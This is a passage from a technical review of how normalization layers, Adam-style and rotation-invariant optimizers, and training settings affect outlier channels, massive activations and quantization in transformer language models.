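He and colleagues also removed the final normalization layer, which comes just before the network turns each vector into a prediction. When they put it back, kurtosis rose in the last few blocks but hardly changed in earlier ones, and perplexity was 0.1 worse. This is some of their best evidence that normalization itself promotes outliers, because only one layer differed and the effect was concentrated in the blocks just before it.

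Removing the final normalization layer can cause problems. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes small models, trained on simple stories, in which a gate gradually phased out normalization. Phasing out only the internal normalization layers left the training curves very similar to the baseline's, but without the final layer, the raw scores for the next token grew rapidly. A network can lower its loss on predictions that are already right by scaling up all its scores, and final normalization limits this. Adding a loss term that kept the scale near a fixed target brought the gradients back to about the size they had with the final layer in place.

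### How much of the reduction comes from removing normalization?

The Outlier Protected block changes several things at once, so a low kurtosis does not by itself show which change was responsible. He and colleagues moved from the standard block to theirs step by step, with three random seeds for each version. The table gives the highest channel kurtosis during training at the input to the second layer, and the highest similarity between token vectors (the root mean square of their pairwise correlations):

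| Version of the 130M model | Peak kurtosis | Peak token similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm with RMSNorm | 131.8 ± 21.2 | 0.72 |
| Add β multipliers | 46.4 ± 14.0 | 0.47 |
| Add QK-normalization | 12.7 ± 10.2 | 0.24 |
| Remove normalization before the feed-forward block | 11.8 ± 8.0 | 0.29 |
| Remove normalization before the queries and keys | 6.4 ± 1.3 | 0.27 |
| Remove normalization before the values (Outlier Protected block) | 4.3 ± 1.5 | 0.17 |

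Most of the reduction in peak kurtosis, from 132 to 13, came from the β multipliers and QK-normalization, with every standard normalization layer still in place. Removing those layers lowered the peak to about 4, but results varied so much between seeds that some of the individual steps may be noise. Another version had no normalization before the values or the feed-forward block, but it also lacked QK-normalization, and its kurtosis peaked at 64. The version with the lowest peak, 2.5, normalized only before and after the query and key matrices.

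Much of the block's low kurtosis therefore comes from the parts meant to compensate for the missing normalization, not from its absence alone. He and colleagues argue more specifically against normalizing before the values and the feed-forward block, because this makes a block's output independent of the size of the residual stream. In line with this, the version that normalized before the values had a sharp early rise in kurtosis, and the two versions with the lowest peaks did not.

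The partial changes do not always preserve performance. In a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters, adding the β multipliers alone cut peak kurtosis by a factor of about ten but raised perplexity by 0.2.

### Why outlier channels go with similar tokens

The token similarities in the table fall roughly in step with kurtosis. He and colleagues derived an identity that explains part of this connection. Let X be the n-by-d matrix of activations used to define channel kurtosis, scaled so that the average squared activation is 1. X has two Gram matrices, which are square tables of dot products. The matrix XᵀX compares every pair of channels across all tokens, and XXᵀ compares every pair of tokens across all channels.

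The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and moving the first factor of a product to the end does not change it. Therefore

$$\text{Tr}(X^\top X\, X^\top X) = \text{Tr}(X X^\top X X^\top)$$

For a symmetric matrix, the trace of its square equals the sum of its squared entries. The two Gram matrices thus have the same sum of squared entries. The diagonal entry of XᵀX for channel j is the channel's total squared activation, n·s_j², where s_j is its root mean square. Squaring these diagonal entries and adding them up gives

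$$\sum_{j} n^2 s_j^4 = n^2 d \cdot \text{channel kurtosis}$$

Separating the diagonal of XᵀX from the rest then produces the identity:

$$n^2 d \cdot \text{channel kurtosis} + \sum_{i \neq j} \left(X^\top X\right)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{a,b} \left(X X^\top\right)_{ab}^2$$

The right side grows as token vectors become more alike. If they all have the same length, it equals nd² when they are orthogonal and n²d² when they are identical. The left side must grow by the same amount, and channel kurtosis is one of its two terms.

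The identity is exact at every step of training, but it does not show that similar tokens cause outliers, because the other term on the left can grow instead. Suppose two tokens with four channels have identical vectors. If both vectors are (2, 0, 0, 0), the first channel is an outlier. The right side is 64, and kurtosis is 4, which accounts for all 64 on the left. If both are (1, 1, 1, 1), there is no outlier. The right side is still 64, but kurtosis is 1 and accounts for only 16, while correlations between channels account for the other 48.

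He and colleagues have a proof for one special case. If activations follow a normal distribution, channels are independent and every pair of tokens has correlation ρ, then kurtosis in a wide layer with many tokens is about 1 + 2ρ². This value rises as tokens become more similar but never exceeds 3, whereas kurtosis in some layers of real models exceeds 1,000. The assumptions roughly describe a wide network before training but fail afterwards, so something about training must concentrate activation size in particular channels.

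The optimizer evidently matters here. SOAP and a close relative of Shampoo produced higher token similarity than Adam but lower kurtosis. The difference appeared in the correlations between channels, as in the second example.

Under Adam, similarity between tokens still predicts kurtosis much better than the overall size of the activations does. The Outlier Protected models' activations peaked at a higher root mean square than those of the standard models with β multipliers (4.46 against 3.97), but their kurtosis was less than a tenth as high. Attention sinks could be one source of the similarity. If every token attends only to the first, the attention block adds the same vector to each token, which makes them more alike. When He and colleagues altered attention so that tokens attended more to themselves, kurtosis mostly fell.

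### Performance at larger scale

On the books corpus, the Outlier Protected block matched the standard block with LayerNorm at three sizes:

| Parameters | Standard block, perplexity | Outlier Protected block, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| 320 million | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.9 | 13.9 |

These runs were short, at 3.3 to 4.2 billion tokens. The standard block is also a weaker baseline than the same block with QK-normalization, which the Outlier Protected block already has. At 320 million parameters, adding QK-normalization lowered the standard block's perplexity to 16.0, slightly better than the Outlier Protected block's.

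He and colleagues then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on about 90 billion tokens of educational web text, or 75 tokens per parameter. The Outlier Protected block's loss stayed close to the standard block's, and its kurtosis was at least ten times lower throughout training. The settings had been tuned for the standard block, so the comparison, if anything, favoured that block.

At 7 billion parameters, the budget allowed training on only 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter. Average kurtosis across layers still rose above 600 in the standard model, but peaked below 10 in the model with the Outlier Protected block, and the losses again matched. This is good evidence that the block prevents the early growth of outliers in a large model, but weak evidence about performance, because a difference could still appear later in a full-length run. The 90-billion-token run is better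 evidence about performance, but it used a smaller model.

Low kurtosis also does not rule out massive activations. The 7-billion-parameter model had 4,096 channels and read texts of 4,096 tokens. If one activation in each text were 800 times as large as each of the others, channel kurtosis would be only about 6.5. The result is therefore better evidence that the model lacks outlier channels than that it lacks massive activations.

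Both large models used plain feed-forward blocks with GELU. He and colleagues avoided SwiGLU, the gated design in most current language models, because it is itself a source of outliers. How well the Outlier Protected block works with SwiGLU is an open question that matters for using the block in current models.

The Outlier Protected block made a 125-million-parameter model much easier to quantize. With default Adam settings, rounding weights and activations to 8 bits raised the model's perplexity from 15.64 to 16.01. With the standard block, perplexity rose from 16.00 to an average of 63.4, with wide variation between repetitions. Training the Outlier Protected model with SOAP reduced its perplexity increase to 0.16.

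Outliers also depend on the data. A vision transformer trained to classify images had largely the same architecture and optimizer as the language models, but with the standard block its average kurtosis peaked at only about 20. By the end of training, it was lower than with the Outlier Protected block.

### Dynamic Tanh and a conflict between two results

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, proposed a simpler replacement. They plotted the inputs of trained LayerNorm layers against their outputs and found that the points often formed an S-shaped curve. For any single token the points lie on a straight line, because LayerNorm divides all its channels by the same number. But tokens with widely spread values have flatter lines, and together the lines form an S. About 99% of points fell in its nearly straight middle part. Dynamic Tanh, or DyT, imitates the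 whole curve with a fixed kind of function:

$$\text{DyT}(x)_i = g_i \tanh(\alpha x_i) + b_i$$

Here g and b are a learned gain and offset for each channel, as in LayerNorm, and α is one learned number for the whole layer. In the vision models examined, α followed the inverse of the activations' standard deviation during training, so it adapts to the typical scale of a layer but cannot adapt to individual tokens.

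With α at 0.5, g at 1 and b at 0, DyT turns the earlier vector (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.46, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46) and the vector (1, 1, 1, 100) into (0.46, 0.46, 0.46, 1). DyT caps the 100, which has no effect on the other channels, whereas under RMSNorm it made them about fifty times smaller. Training a transformer with DyT therefore tests directly whether it can do without the shrinking effect of outliers.

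Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models of 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. Final training losses with DyT were 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm at the two smaller sizes and equal at the two larger ones. Average scores on 15 benchmarks were the same to three decimal places. For language models, they had to change the starting value of α and add a learned multiplier after the token embeddings. In vision transformers, training diverged without the tanh, even when they kept α.

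Two later studies measured outliers under DyT and reached opposite conclusions about performance. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it matched RMSNorm, while Qiu and colleagues found it much worse:

| | Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 billion | 2 billion |
| Layers | 32 | 28 |
| Stated training tokens | 100 billion | 120 billion |
| Peak learning rate, RMSNorm | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |
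| Peak learning rate, DyT | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| Result with RMSNorm | perplexity 10.1 | loss 1.964 |
| Result with DyT | perplexity 10.0 | loss 2.216 |
| Largest activation, RMSNorm | 3,818 | about 6,000 |
| Largest activation, DyT | 153 | 73 |

They agree that DyT nearly eliminates massive activations. The disagreement about performance is large, since a loss gap of 0.252 means a perplexity about 29% higher. (The paper prints the gap as 0.259, which is the difference from a baseline with gated attention.)

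The clearest difference between the set-ups is the learning rate. Qiu and colleagues found that DyT diverged quickly at the baseline's rate. They tried four lower rates, and only the lowest, 0.0005, worked. The loss gap is therefore between RMSNorm at 0.0043 and DyT at a rate almost nine times lower. They report no result for RMSNorm at 0.0005, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from DyT and how much from the lower rate.

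A sweep by Sun, Canziani and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a low learning rate can raise the loss. Their standard model had a perplexity of 10.0 at a rate of 0.0006 and 11.8 at one-eighth of that rate, a difference of about 0.17 in loss. The low rate could plausibly account for a good part of the 0.252, though this is an inference across models that differ in size, data and learning-rate range. The same sweep suggests that the learning rate put DyT at little disadvantage in their own comparison. RMSNorm scored 10.1 at the rate they used for both models, 10.0 at double that rate and 10.2 at four times it.

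The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that DyT performs about as well as RMSNorm at modest learning rates but does not tolerate high ones. If so, DyT is at a disadvantage wherever a high rate produces a better model. Testing this would require training models with each method in the same set-up, at the same series of learning rates.

Other differences seem less likely to explain the conflict. Depth seems an unlikely cause because DyT succeeded in the deeper of the two models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which total 10 billion tokens, not 100 billion, so the length of their training run is uncertain. If the smaller figure is right, their match covers only an early stage of training. But Zhu and colleagues found a close match after 200 billion tokens, so a short run is probably not the reason. The starting value of α may well matter,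 but neither of the two later papers reports it.

Qiu and colleagues attribute DyT's poor result to the loss of outlier-driven rescaling, their term for a network's use of large values to shrink the others during normalization. The experiment alone cannot establish this, because replacing RMSNorm with DyT also removes the other effects of dividing by a token's overall size, such as the smaller gradients that long vectors receive. But Qiu and colleagues narrowed the gap to 0.018 by adding learned gates to the attention and DyT layers, which suggests that some form of rescaling helps.

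Like DyT, the Outlier Protected block prevents a large value in the residual stream from shrinking the inputs to the values and the feed-forward block. Yet it matched the standard block at a learning rate of 0.001, at which DyT diverged for Qiu and colleagues. The models and data differ, so this isn't a controlled test, but it counts against the idea that a transformer needs this kind of shrinking to train at that rate.

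Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, describe DyT as "fragile at depth" and reintroduce some activation statistics. Their layer computes exact statistics once per block, uses them to keep the tanh's inputs out of the range where it flattens, and approximates the second normalization. They report better stability, with training 1.6% faster on average than with RMSNorm. Because the statistics can depend on large values, the design may also let outliers regain some influence over other channels.

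*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) keeps the strictly channel-by-channel approach. After a large search over functions, the researchers chose Derf, which replaces tanh(αx) with erf(αx + s). Here erf is another S-shaped function and s is a learned shift. Derf outperformed LayerNorm, RMSNorm and DyT on images, speech and DNA sequences. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to better generalization rather than a closer fit to the training data. That advantage may be smaller in language-model pretraining, where a model typically sees most of its text only once.

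### Moving normalization instead of removing it

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained two models that keep vector-wide normalization but place it differently. The first has a sandwich layout, in which a second RMSNorm acts on a block's output before it joins the residual stream:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \text{RMSNorm}(F(\text{RMSNorm}(h)))$$

The second keeps normalization at the output but replaces the one at the attention block's input with normalization of the queries and keys, following the Olmo 3 models. All other settings stayed the same. The sink ratio in the table is the share of attention heads in which one early token gets more than 0.3 of the attention on average:

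| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich with QK-normalization | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DyT | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three alternatives had much smaller massive activations and slightly lower perplexity than the pre-norm model. None of them removed attention sinks, and DyT had the most. Networks can therefore form attention sinks without massive activations, even though massive activations help produce them in the pre-norm layout.

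The sandwich layout limits how much a single block can add to a channel. Before the gain is applied, RMSNorm's output in any channel cannot exceed the square root of the number of channels, which is 64 in this model. With all gains at 1, a value of 520 would need contributions from at least nine blocks. A single pre-norm block has no such limit and can add thousands.

A maximum activation of 520 may still be large enough to shrink the other channels. If a token's other 4,095 activations were around size 1, their combined length would be about 64, so the value of 520 would dominate the normalization at the next block's input. The sandwich result therefore shows that the network does not need activations in the thousands, but the network may still use large values to rescale the others.

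The version with QK-normalization is more informative because its largest activation is much smaller. Sun, Canziani and colleagues take this to confirm that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. But the change also affects the input to the attention values, so the experiment does not isolate the queries and keys.

Still, the finding fits the step-by-step results for the Outlier Protected block, where QK-normalization greatly reduced kurtosis in much smaller models trained on different data. But those experiments measured channel kurtosis, while the finding is based on the largest activation, so neither shows whether QK-normalization reduces both kinds of outlier in the same large model.

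## Changing the optimizer: Adam settings, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Nearly all the normalization experiments used AdamW, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from the optimizer. The architecture gives little reason for large values to collect in single channels, because rotating the residual stream and the weight matrices together doesn't change what the network computes, except for small details such as separate gains for each channel. Something in training must therefore favor the channel axes, and Adam is the obvious candidate because it scales each parameter separately.

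### Why Adam can favour particular channels

For a parameter w with gradient g, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how far back the averages reach, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero.) Such an optimizer is called diagonal because its scaling amounts to multiplying the gradient by a diagonal matrix.

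On the first step, m/√v is the sign of the gradient. Ignoring the learning rate, if a network has two parameters and the gradient is (1, 0), Adam's step is (1, 0), which has length 1. Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), and Adam's step becomes (1, 1), which has length 1.41. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step proportional to the gradient, so its step would have length 1 in both cases.

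This shows that Adam depends on the choice of axes, but not why large values should end up on one of them. Gradient noise may be the reason. Suppose the first parameter's gradient is 0.0001 at every step, while the second's alternates between 0.01 and −0.01. For the first parameter, m and √v are equal, so Adam takes a full-sized step every time. The second parameter's steps cancel out. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each new parameter's gradient mixes the steady signal with the noise. √v is then about 0.007 for both, and the average step in the steady direction shrinks from 1 to 0.014 times the learning rate. Adam therefore moves quickly in a direction with little gradient noise only if that direction lies along an axis.

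This is a toy example, but a measurement in trained networks fits it. McClendon and colleagues examined the weights that write to the largest channels in Pythia. The raw gradient made these weights grow at about a hundredth of the rate needed to offset weight decay. After Adam's scaling, their growth exceeded the decay, while growth for randomly chosen channels stayed near zero. The scaled growth was similar for channels that later stayed large and those that collapsed, so it helps explain how large channels persist but not which ones do.

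### Training with rotated axes

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why outliers align with particular channels. Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels, of which 20 to 60 in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value on at least one token. They first gave it an RMSNorm with a single gain shared by all channels, so that no operation on the residual stream depended on the axes. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss of 3.02, so rounding errors in the forward computation did not explain the alignment.

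They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the blocks and the residual stream. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation each time a block read from or wrote to the stream. Both ended with practically the same loss as the standard model, and their residual streams had a per-token kurtosis of almost exactly 3, the value for a normal distribution.

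The two models have low kurtosis for different reasons. When Elhage and colleagues looked at the shared-rotation model in the axes its blocks used, the tails were as heavy as in the standard model, so the rotation had only hidden the outliers from the measure. With independent rotations, only slight tails remained in the blocks' own axes. Outlier channels therefore seem to need many layers that work in the same axes. The network trained just as well without them, which is good evidence that they are dispensable at this size, though kurtosis could have missed a large component that wasn't aligned with any axis.

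Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively, because they had ruled out other possible causes but had not changed the optimizer. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD and momentum. Excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Caples and Neuhaus call the result conclusive. It shows that changing the optimizer is enough to prevent outlier channels in this small model, but it doesn't isolate Adam's dependence on the choice of axes as the cause, because SGD differs from Adam in other ways too.

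OrthoAdam, which Kaul introduced, is a closer comparison because it keeps Adam's scaling. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes the Adam step in the rotated axes and rotates the step back. Kaul tested it in GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. Some used softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax's denominator so that a head can give little attention to every token:

| Optimizer | Softmax | Normalization | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
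|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | softmax-1 | RMSNorm, single gain | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | softmax-1 | RMSNorm, single gain | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | softmax-1 | RMSNorm, single gain | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD, 8 times longer | softmax-1 | RMSNorm, single gain | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | RMSNorm, single gain | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | standard | RMSNorm, single gain | 323.0 | 27.3 |
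| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | RMSNorm, gain per channel | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |

(This is kurtosis per token. RMSProp is roughly Adam without the averaged gradient m.)

Rotating Adam's axes, as OrthoAdam does, reduced kurtosis from 140 to 3 at almost the same perplexity, but only in combination with softmax-1 and a single gain. In a 60-million-parameter GPT-2, OrthoAdam alone cut the kurtosis of later tokens from 77.9 to 10.6 but that of the first token only from 313.8 to 260.8. It removed most of the outlier channels but left the massive activations. In a 130-million-parameter LLaMA2-style model, OrthoAdam alone had no effect even on later tokens (170.0 before, 169.5 after), though adding softmax-1 cut their kurtosis to 6.9. Kaul's description of Adam as the main cause of outliers is therefore too simple. At 1.4 billion parameters, the full combination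 lowered the kurtosis of later tokens from 351.9 to 3.0, and perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3.

Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) describes a similar test on a GPT-2 with 125 million parameters. A full rotation matrix would have had 125 million rows, so the researchers repeatedly shuffled the parameters and rotated them in small groups. Adam was highly sensitive to this. The results probably differ from those of Elhage and colleagues and of Kaul because the shuffling mixed weights from all over the network. Elhage and colleagues rotated only the residual stream, and Kaul rotated each set of weights separately. Adam seems to benefit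 from some of the axes it works in, but apparently not from the channel axes of the residual stream.

### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

A non-diagonal optimizer can choose better axes than random ones by using the gradients themselves. Let G be the gradient of a weight matrix W, and M its running average. Shampoo keeps two more averages, L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, and updates the weights by

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, L^{-1/4}\, M\, R^{-1/4}$$

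Versions of Shampoo use different exponents, and all add a small constant for stability. If the rows of W correspond to residual-stream channels, L records how the gradients of different channels vary together, whereas Adam's v holds only each parameter's own squared gradient.

SOAP uses L and R only to find the axes. Let the columns of Q_L and Q_R be the eigenvectors of L and R, which are perpendicular directions that each matrix stretches without turning. SOAP rotates the gradient into these axes, runs Adam there to get a step N, and rotates the step back:

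$$G' = Q_L^\top G\, Q_R, \qquad N = \text{Adam}(G'), \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, Q_L N Q_R^\top$$

Rotating the channels by a matrix P changes the gradient from G to PG and the eigenvectors from Q_L to PQ_L. The rotations cancel inside G′, because (PQ_L)ᵀPG = Q_LᵀG. Adam's input is therefore unchanged, and the final step is P times the old one. In the earlier example with one quiet and one noisy direction, SOAP would find the quiet direction at any angle.

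Muon drops Adam's scaling altogether. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, it adds up gradients with momentum, takes the singular value decomposition of the result and replaces every nonzero singular value by 1:

$$B \leftarrow \mu B + G, \qquad B = U S V^\top, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^\top$$

The columns of U and V are perpendicular directions, and the singular values in S measure how strongly B acts along each of them. Muon sets these values to 1, so the update is equally strong in all these directions. Rotating the channels turns B into PB = (PU)SVᵀ, so the step becomes PUVᵀ, which is the old step rotated in the same way. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), written as one-column matrices, each have only one singular value, the column's length. Muon divides by it, so both steps have length 1.

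Muon and Shampoo are closely related. If Shampoo computes L and R from a single gradient G = USVᵀ, then L^(−1/4) = US^(−1/2)Uᵀ and R^(−1/4) = VS^(−1/2)Vᵀ. Its step is then UVᵀ, the same as Muon's.

A full singular value decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few Newton–Schulz iterations, which need only matrix multiplication. In the simplest version,

$$X \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2} X - \tfrac{1}{2} X X^\top X$$

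This leaves the singular directions unchanged and changes each singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. Over four iterations, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. The method works only if the singular values start in a suitable range, so Muon first divides B by its overall size. *ROOT* (2025) points out that extreme entries in the gradient can distort this scaling. A singular value that starts at 0.01, for example, would reach only about 0.05 after four iterations.

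Muon's updates don't depend on the channel axes, but Muon doesn't usually train the whole model. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that training programs typically pair it with Adam for parameters such as embeddings and biases. The embeddings write directly into the residual stream, so Adam can still favour particular channels there. This is one reason why Muon alone may not be enough to prevent outliers.

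Unlike SGD, these optimizers don't avoid outliers by training slowly. Muon can train language models up to about twice as fast as Adam. Wang and colleagues compared Muon and Adam at equal loss in a 124-million-parameter model. The two optimizers' updates were about equally large, but the curvature along Adam's was on average 1.76 times that along Muon's, and this curvature cancels part of the progress a step would otherwise make.

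### Do these optimizers reduce outliers?

He and colleagues separated the effect of the rotation from that of the scaling rule. In 130-million-parameter pre-norm models, they compared AdamW with SOAP, which is essentially AdamW in Shampoo's axes. They also compared AdaFactor, a diagonal optimizer that uses less memory, with its rotated version. In both comparisons the rotated optimizer produced much lower kurtosis, and the result held with other batch sizes and learning-rate schedules. SGD also produced fewer outliers than Adam on a simple image classifier that both trained at similar speeds, so slow training is not the only reason for SGD's low kurtosis.

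SOAP also makes token vectors more alike than Adam does, so its activations apparently still had a strong component shared across tokens and spread over many channels. The lower kurtosis helps quantization, but it is weak evidence that the network stopped using such a component.

Vlassis and colleagues found high max-to-median ratios with Shampoo, so one should not assume that non-diagonal optimizers always reduce outliers. But they measured those ratios at the end of the network, where He and colleagues found that the most extreme outliers rarely occur. The two studies also used different Shampoo variants, architectures and learning rates, so both results can be right.

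One result that appeared to favor Muon came from an experiment that did not use it. Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026), in *Advancing Model Refinement*, reported that models fine-tuned with Muon lost less accuracy at 4 bits than models fine-tuned with Adam on six of eight benchmarks. They later found that their software had replaced both optimizers with AdamW. Repeated quantizations of the same model also differed by up to several points, so small differences between optimizers in tests like this are weak evidence unless the tests are repeated.

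### Lower learning rates and a larger epsilon

Changing Adam's settings is simpler than replacing Adam. In 130-million-parameter models, lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced kurtosis without slowing training. Vlassis and colleagues also found that the max-to-median ratio rose with the learning rate for all six optimizers they tested.

He et al. offer a partial explanation. They split the change in kurtosis at each step into terms with different powers of the learning rate η, and found that the growth came mainly from the terms in η² and higher. If a team halves the learning rate and doubles the number of steps, the total of the terms in η stays about the same, but the total of the terms in η² falls by half. Large steps can therefore produce outliers that smaller steps towards the same loss would partly avoid.

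Massive activations don't follow the same pattern. Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied one setting at a time in their 7-billion-parameter model, whose standard settings were a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and a β₂ of 0.95:

| Setting | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 1,447 |
| Learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 2,251 |
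| Learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 3,773 |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 2,723 |
| β₂ of 0.9 | 10.1 | 2,832 |
| β₂ of 0.999 | 10.7 | 1,855 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 1,848 |

As the learning rate increased, the largest activation rose, levelled off and then fell. The lowest rate reduced the largest activation by more than half but gave by far the worst perplexity. Doubling the training data reduced it by about as much and improved perplexity, so a good model does not need the largest massive activations.

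Raising ε makes Adam less adaptive. Changing ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ shrinks the step about elevenfold for a parameter with √v = 10⁻⁶, but by only 1% for one with √v = 10⁻³. A larger ε therefore mainly weakens the boost Adam gives to small, steady gradients, and Adam behaves more like SGD for these parameters.

At 130 million parameters, He and colleagues could raise ε and reduce outliers without slowing training. At 7 billion, the same change, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, cut the standard model's peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, as low as in the Outlier Protected block, but slowed convergence markedly. Small experiments are therefore an unreliable guide to choosing ε, because the size of typical gradients varies between models. A value that affects a few parameters in one model may slow down most parameters in another.

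### Architecture and optimizer together

He and colleagues tested the optimizer settings with three kinds of block, using a 125-million-parameter model called OPT-125m and about 12 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. Besides the standard pre-norm block and their own Outlier Protected block, they included a pre-norm block with gated attention, in which a learned gate can turn down a head's output. They changed the settings cumulatively. First they removed dropout, the random zeroing of values during training. Next they raised the learning rate from 0.0004 to 0.001, and then they raised ε to 10⁻⁵. In the last version, SOAP replaced AdamW and ε went back to 10⁻⁸. The table gives channel kurtosis averaged over layers after training, and perplexity before and after rounding weights and activations to 8 bits:

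| Block | Training settings | Kurtosis | Perplexity | 8-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | Default AdamW | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 ± 50.1 |
| Pre-norm | No dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 ± 25.0 |
| Pre-norm | Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 ± 10.7 |
| Pre-norm | Larger ε | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 ± 87.5 |
| Pre-norm | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 ± 0.12 |
| Gated attention | Default AdamW | 4.5 | 15.63 | 16.2 ± 0.09 |
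| Gated attention | No dropout | 28.8 | 15.08 | 18.7 ± 0.09 |
| Gated attention | Higher learning rate | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 ± 0.09 |
| Gated attention | Larger ε | 16.0 | 14.78 | 15.54 ± 0.01 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 ± 0.01 |
| Outlier Protected | Default AdamW | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 ± 0.01 |
| Outlier Protected | No dropout | 7.1 | 15.15 | 15.78 ± 0.03 |
| Outlier Protected | Higher learning rate | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 ± 0.01 |
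| Outlier Protected | Larger ε | 6.0 | 14.89 | 15.62 ± 0.02 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 ± 0.01 |

The ranges come from repeating the quantization three times with different data, not from training each model three times.

The effect of SOAP is clearest in comparison with AdamW at the higher learning rate, because ε is also the same and only the optimizer differs. In the pre-norm model, SOAP cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and the perplexity added by 8-bit rounding from about 44 to 1.6. Changing the optimizer can therefore prevent most of the outliers that AdamW would produce, even with the usual normalization layers. In the Outlier Protected model, SOAP cut kurtosis from 12.0 to 1.2, close to the minimum of 1, and perplexity was 14.87 at 8 bits, against 14.71 unquantized. The Outlier Protected block and SOAP evidently work better together than either does alone.

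SOAP also gave the lowest unquantized perplexity with every block, so reducing outliers did not visibly hurt performance. However, the better optimizer may have offset a loss that would show up in a comparison with an equally well-trained model that has outliers. SOAP also requires more computation because each step needs extra matrix operations. He and colleagues left non-diagonal optimizers at larger scales to future work.

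Other rows are less consistent. With gated attention, SOAP reduced kurtosis only from 28.8 to 16.7, no better than a larger ε. In the pre-norm model, the larger ε lowered kurtosis but made 8-bit perplexity worse, although that perplexity varied widely. Removing dropout raised kurtosis in all three blocks, so a setting that researchers usually choose for other reasons can change the result considerably. The gated model without dropout had slightly higher kurtosis than the default pre-norm model (28.8 against 25.6), yet rounding raised its perplexity by 3.6, compared with 47 for the pre-norm model.

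### Weight decay

Turning off weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, raised the largest activation in the 7-billion-parameter model from 3,818 to 12,275 and perplexity from 10.1 to 10.4. The share of heads with attention sinks fell from 46.0% to 33.8%. The drop in sinks fits the result of Gu and colleagues that stronger decay produces more sinks. Massive activations can therefore triple in size while sinks become less common.

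The continued runs of McClendon and colleagues, with and without decay, give more direct evidence of cause and effect. They explain the rise and peak of a massive activation as a balance. Let w be the weights that write to its channel, and u the gradient after Adam's scaling. AdamW updates these weights by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w)$$

where λ is the weight decay. The gradient makes w grow at a relative rate

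$$F = -\frac{\langle w, u\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

and decay shrinks it at the rate λ. The weights grow while F exceeds λ and stop growing when the two are equal.

This balance can account for the earlier square-root rule that the peak size of the massive activation is roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so a fourfold increase in weight decay should roughly halve the peak. If activation size is proportional to the size of w, the rule implies that F is inversely proportional to the square of that size. The researchers chose this relationship to match the measured peaks, so the match is not an independent test. But the relationship also implies that the size of w should grow with the square root of training time before weight decay has much effect, and their measurements showed this growth. Without weight decay, the activation did not peak during the run.

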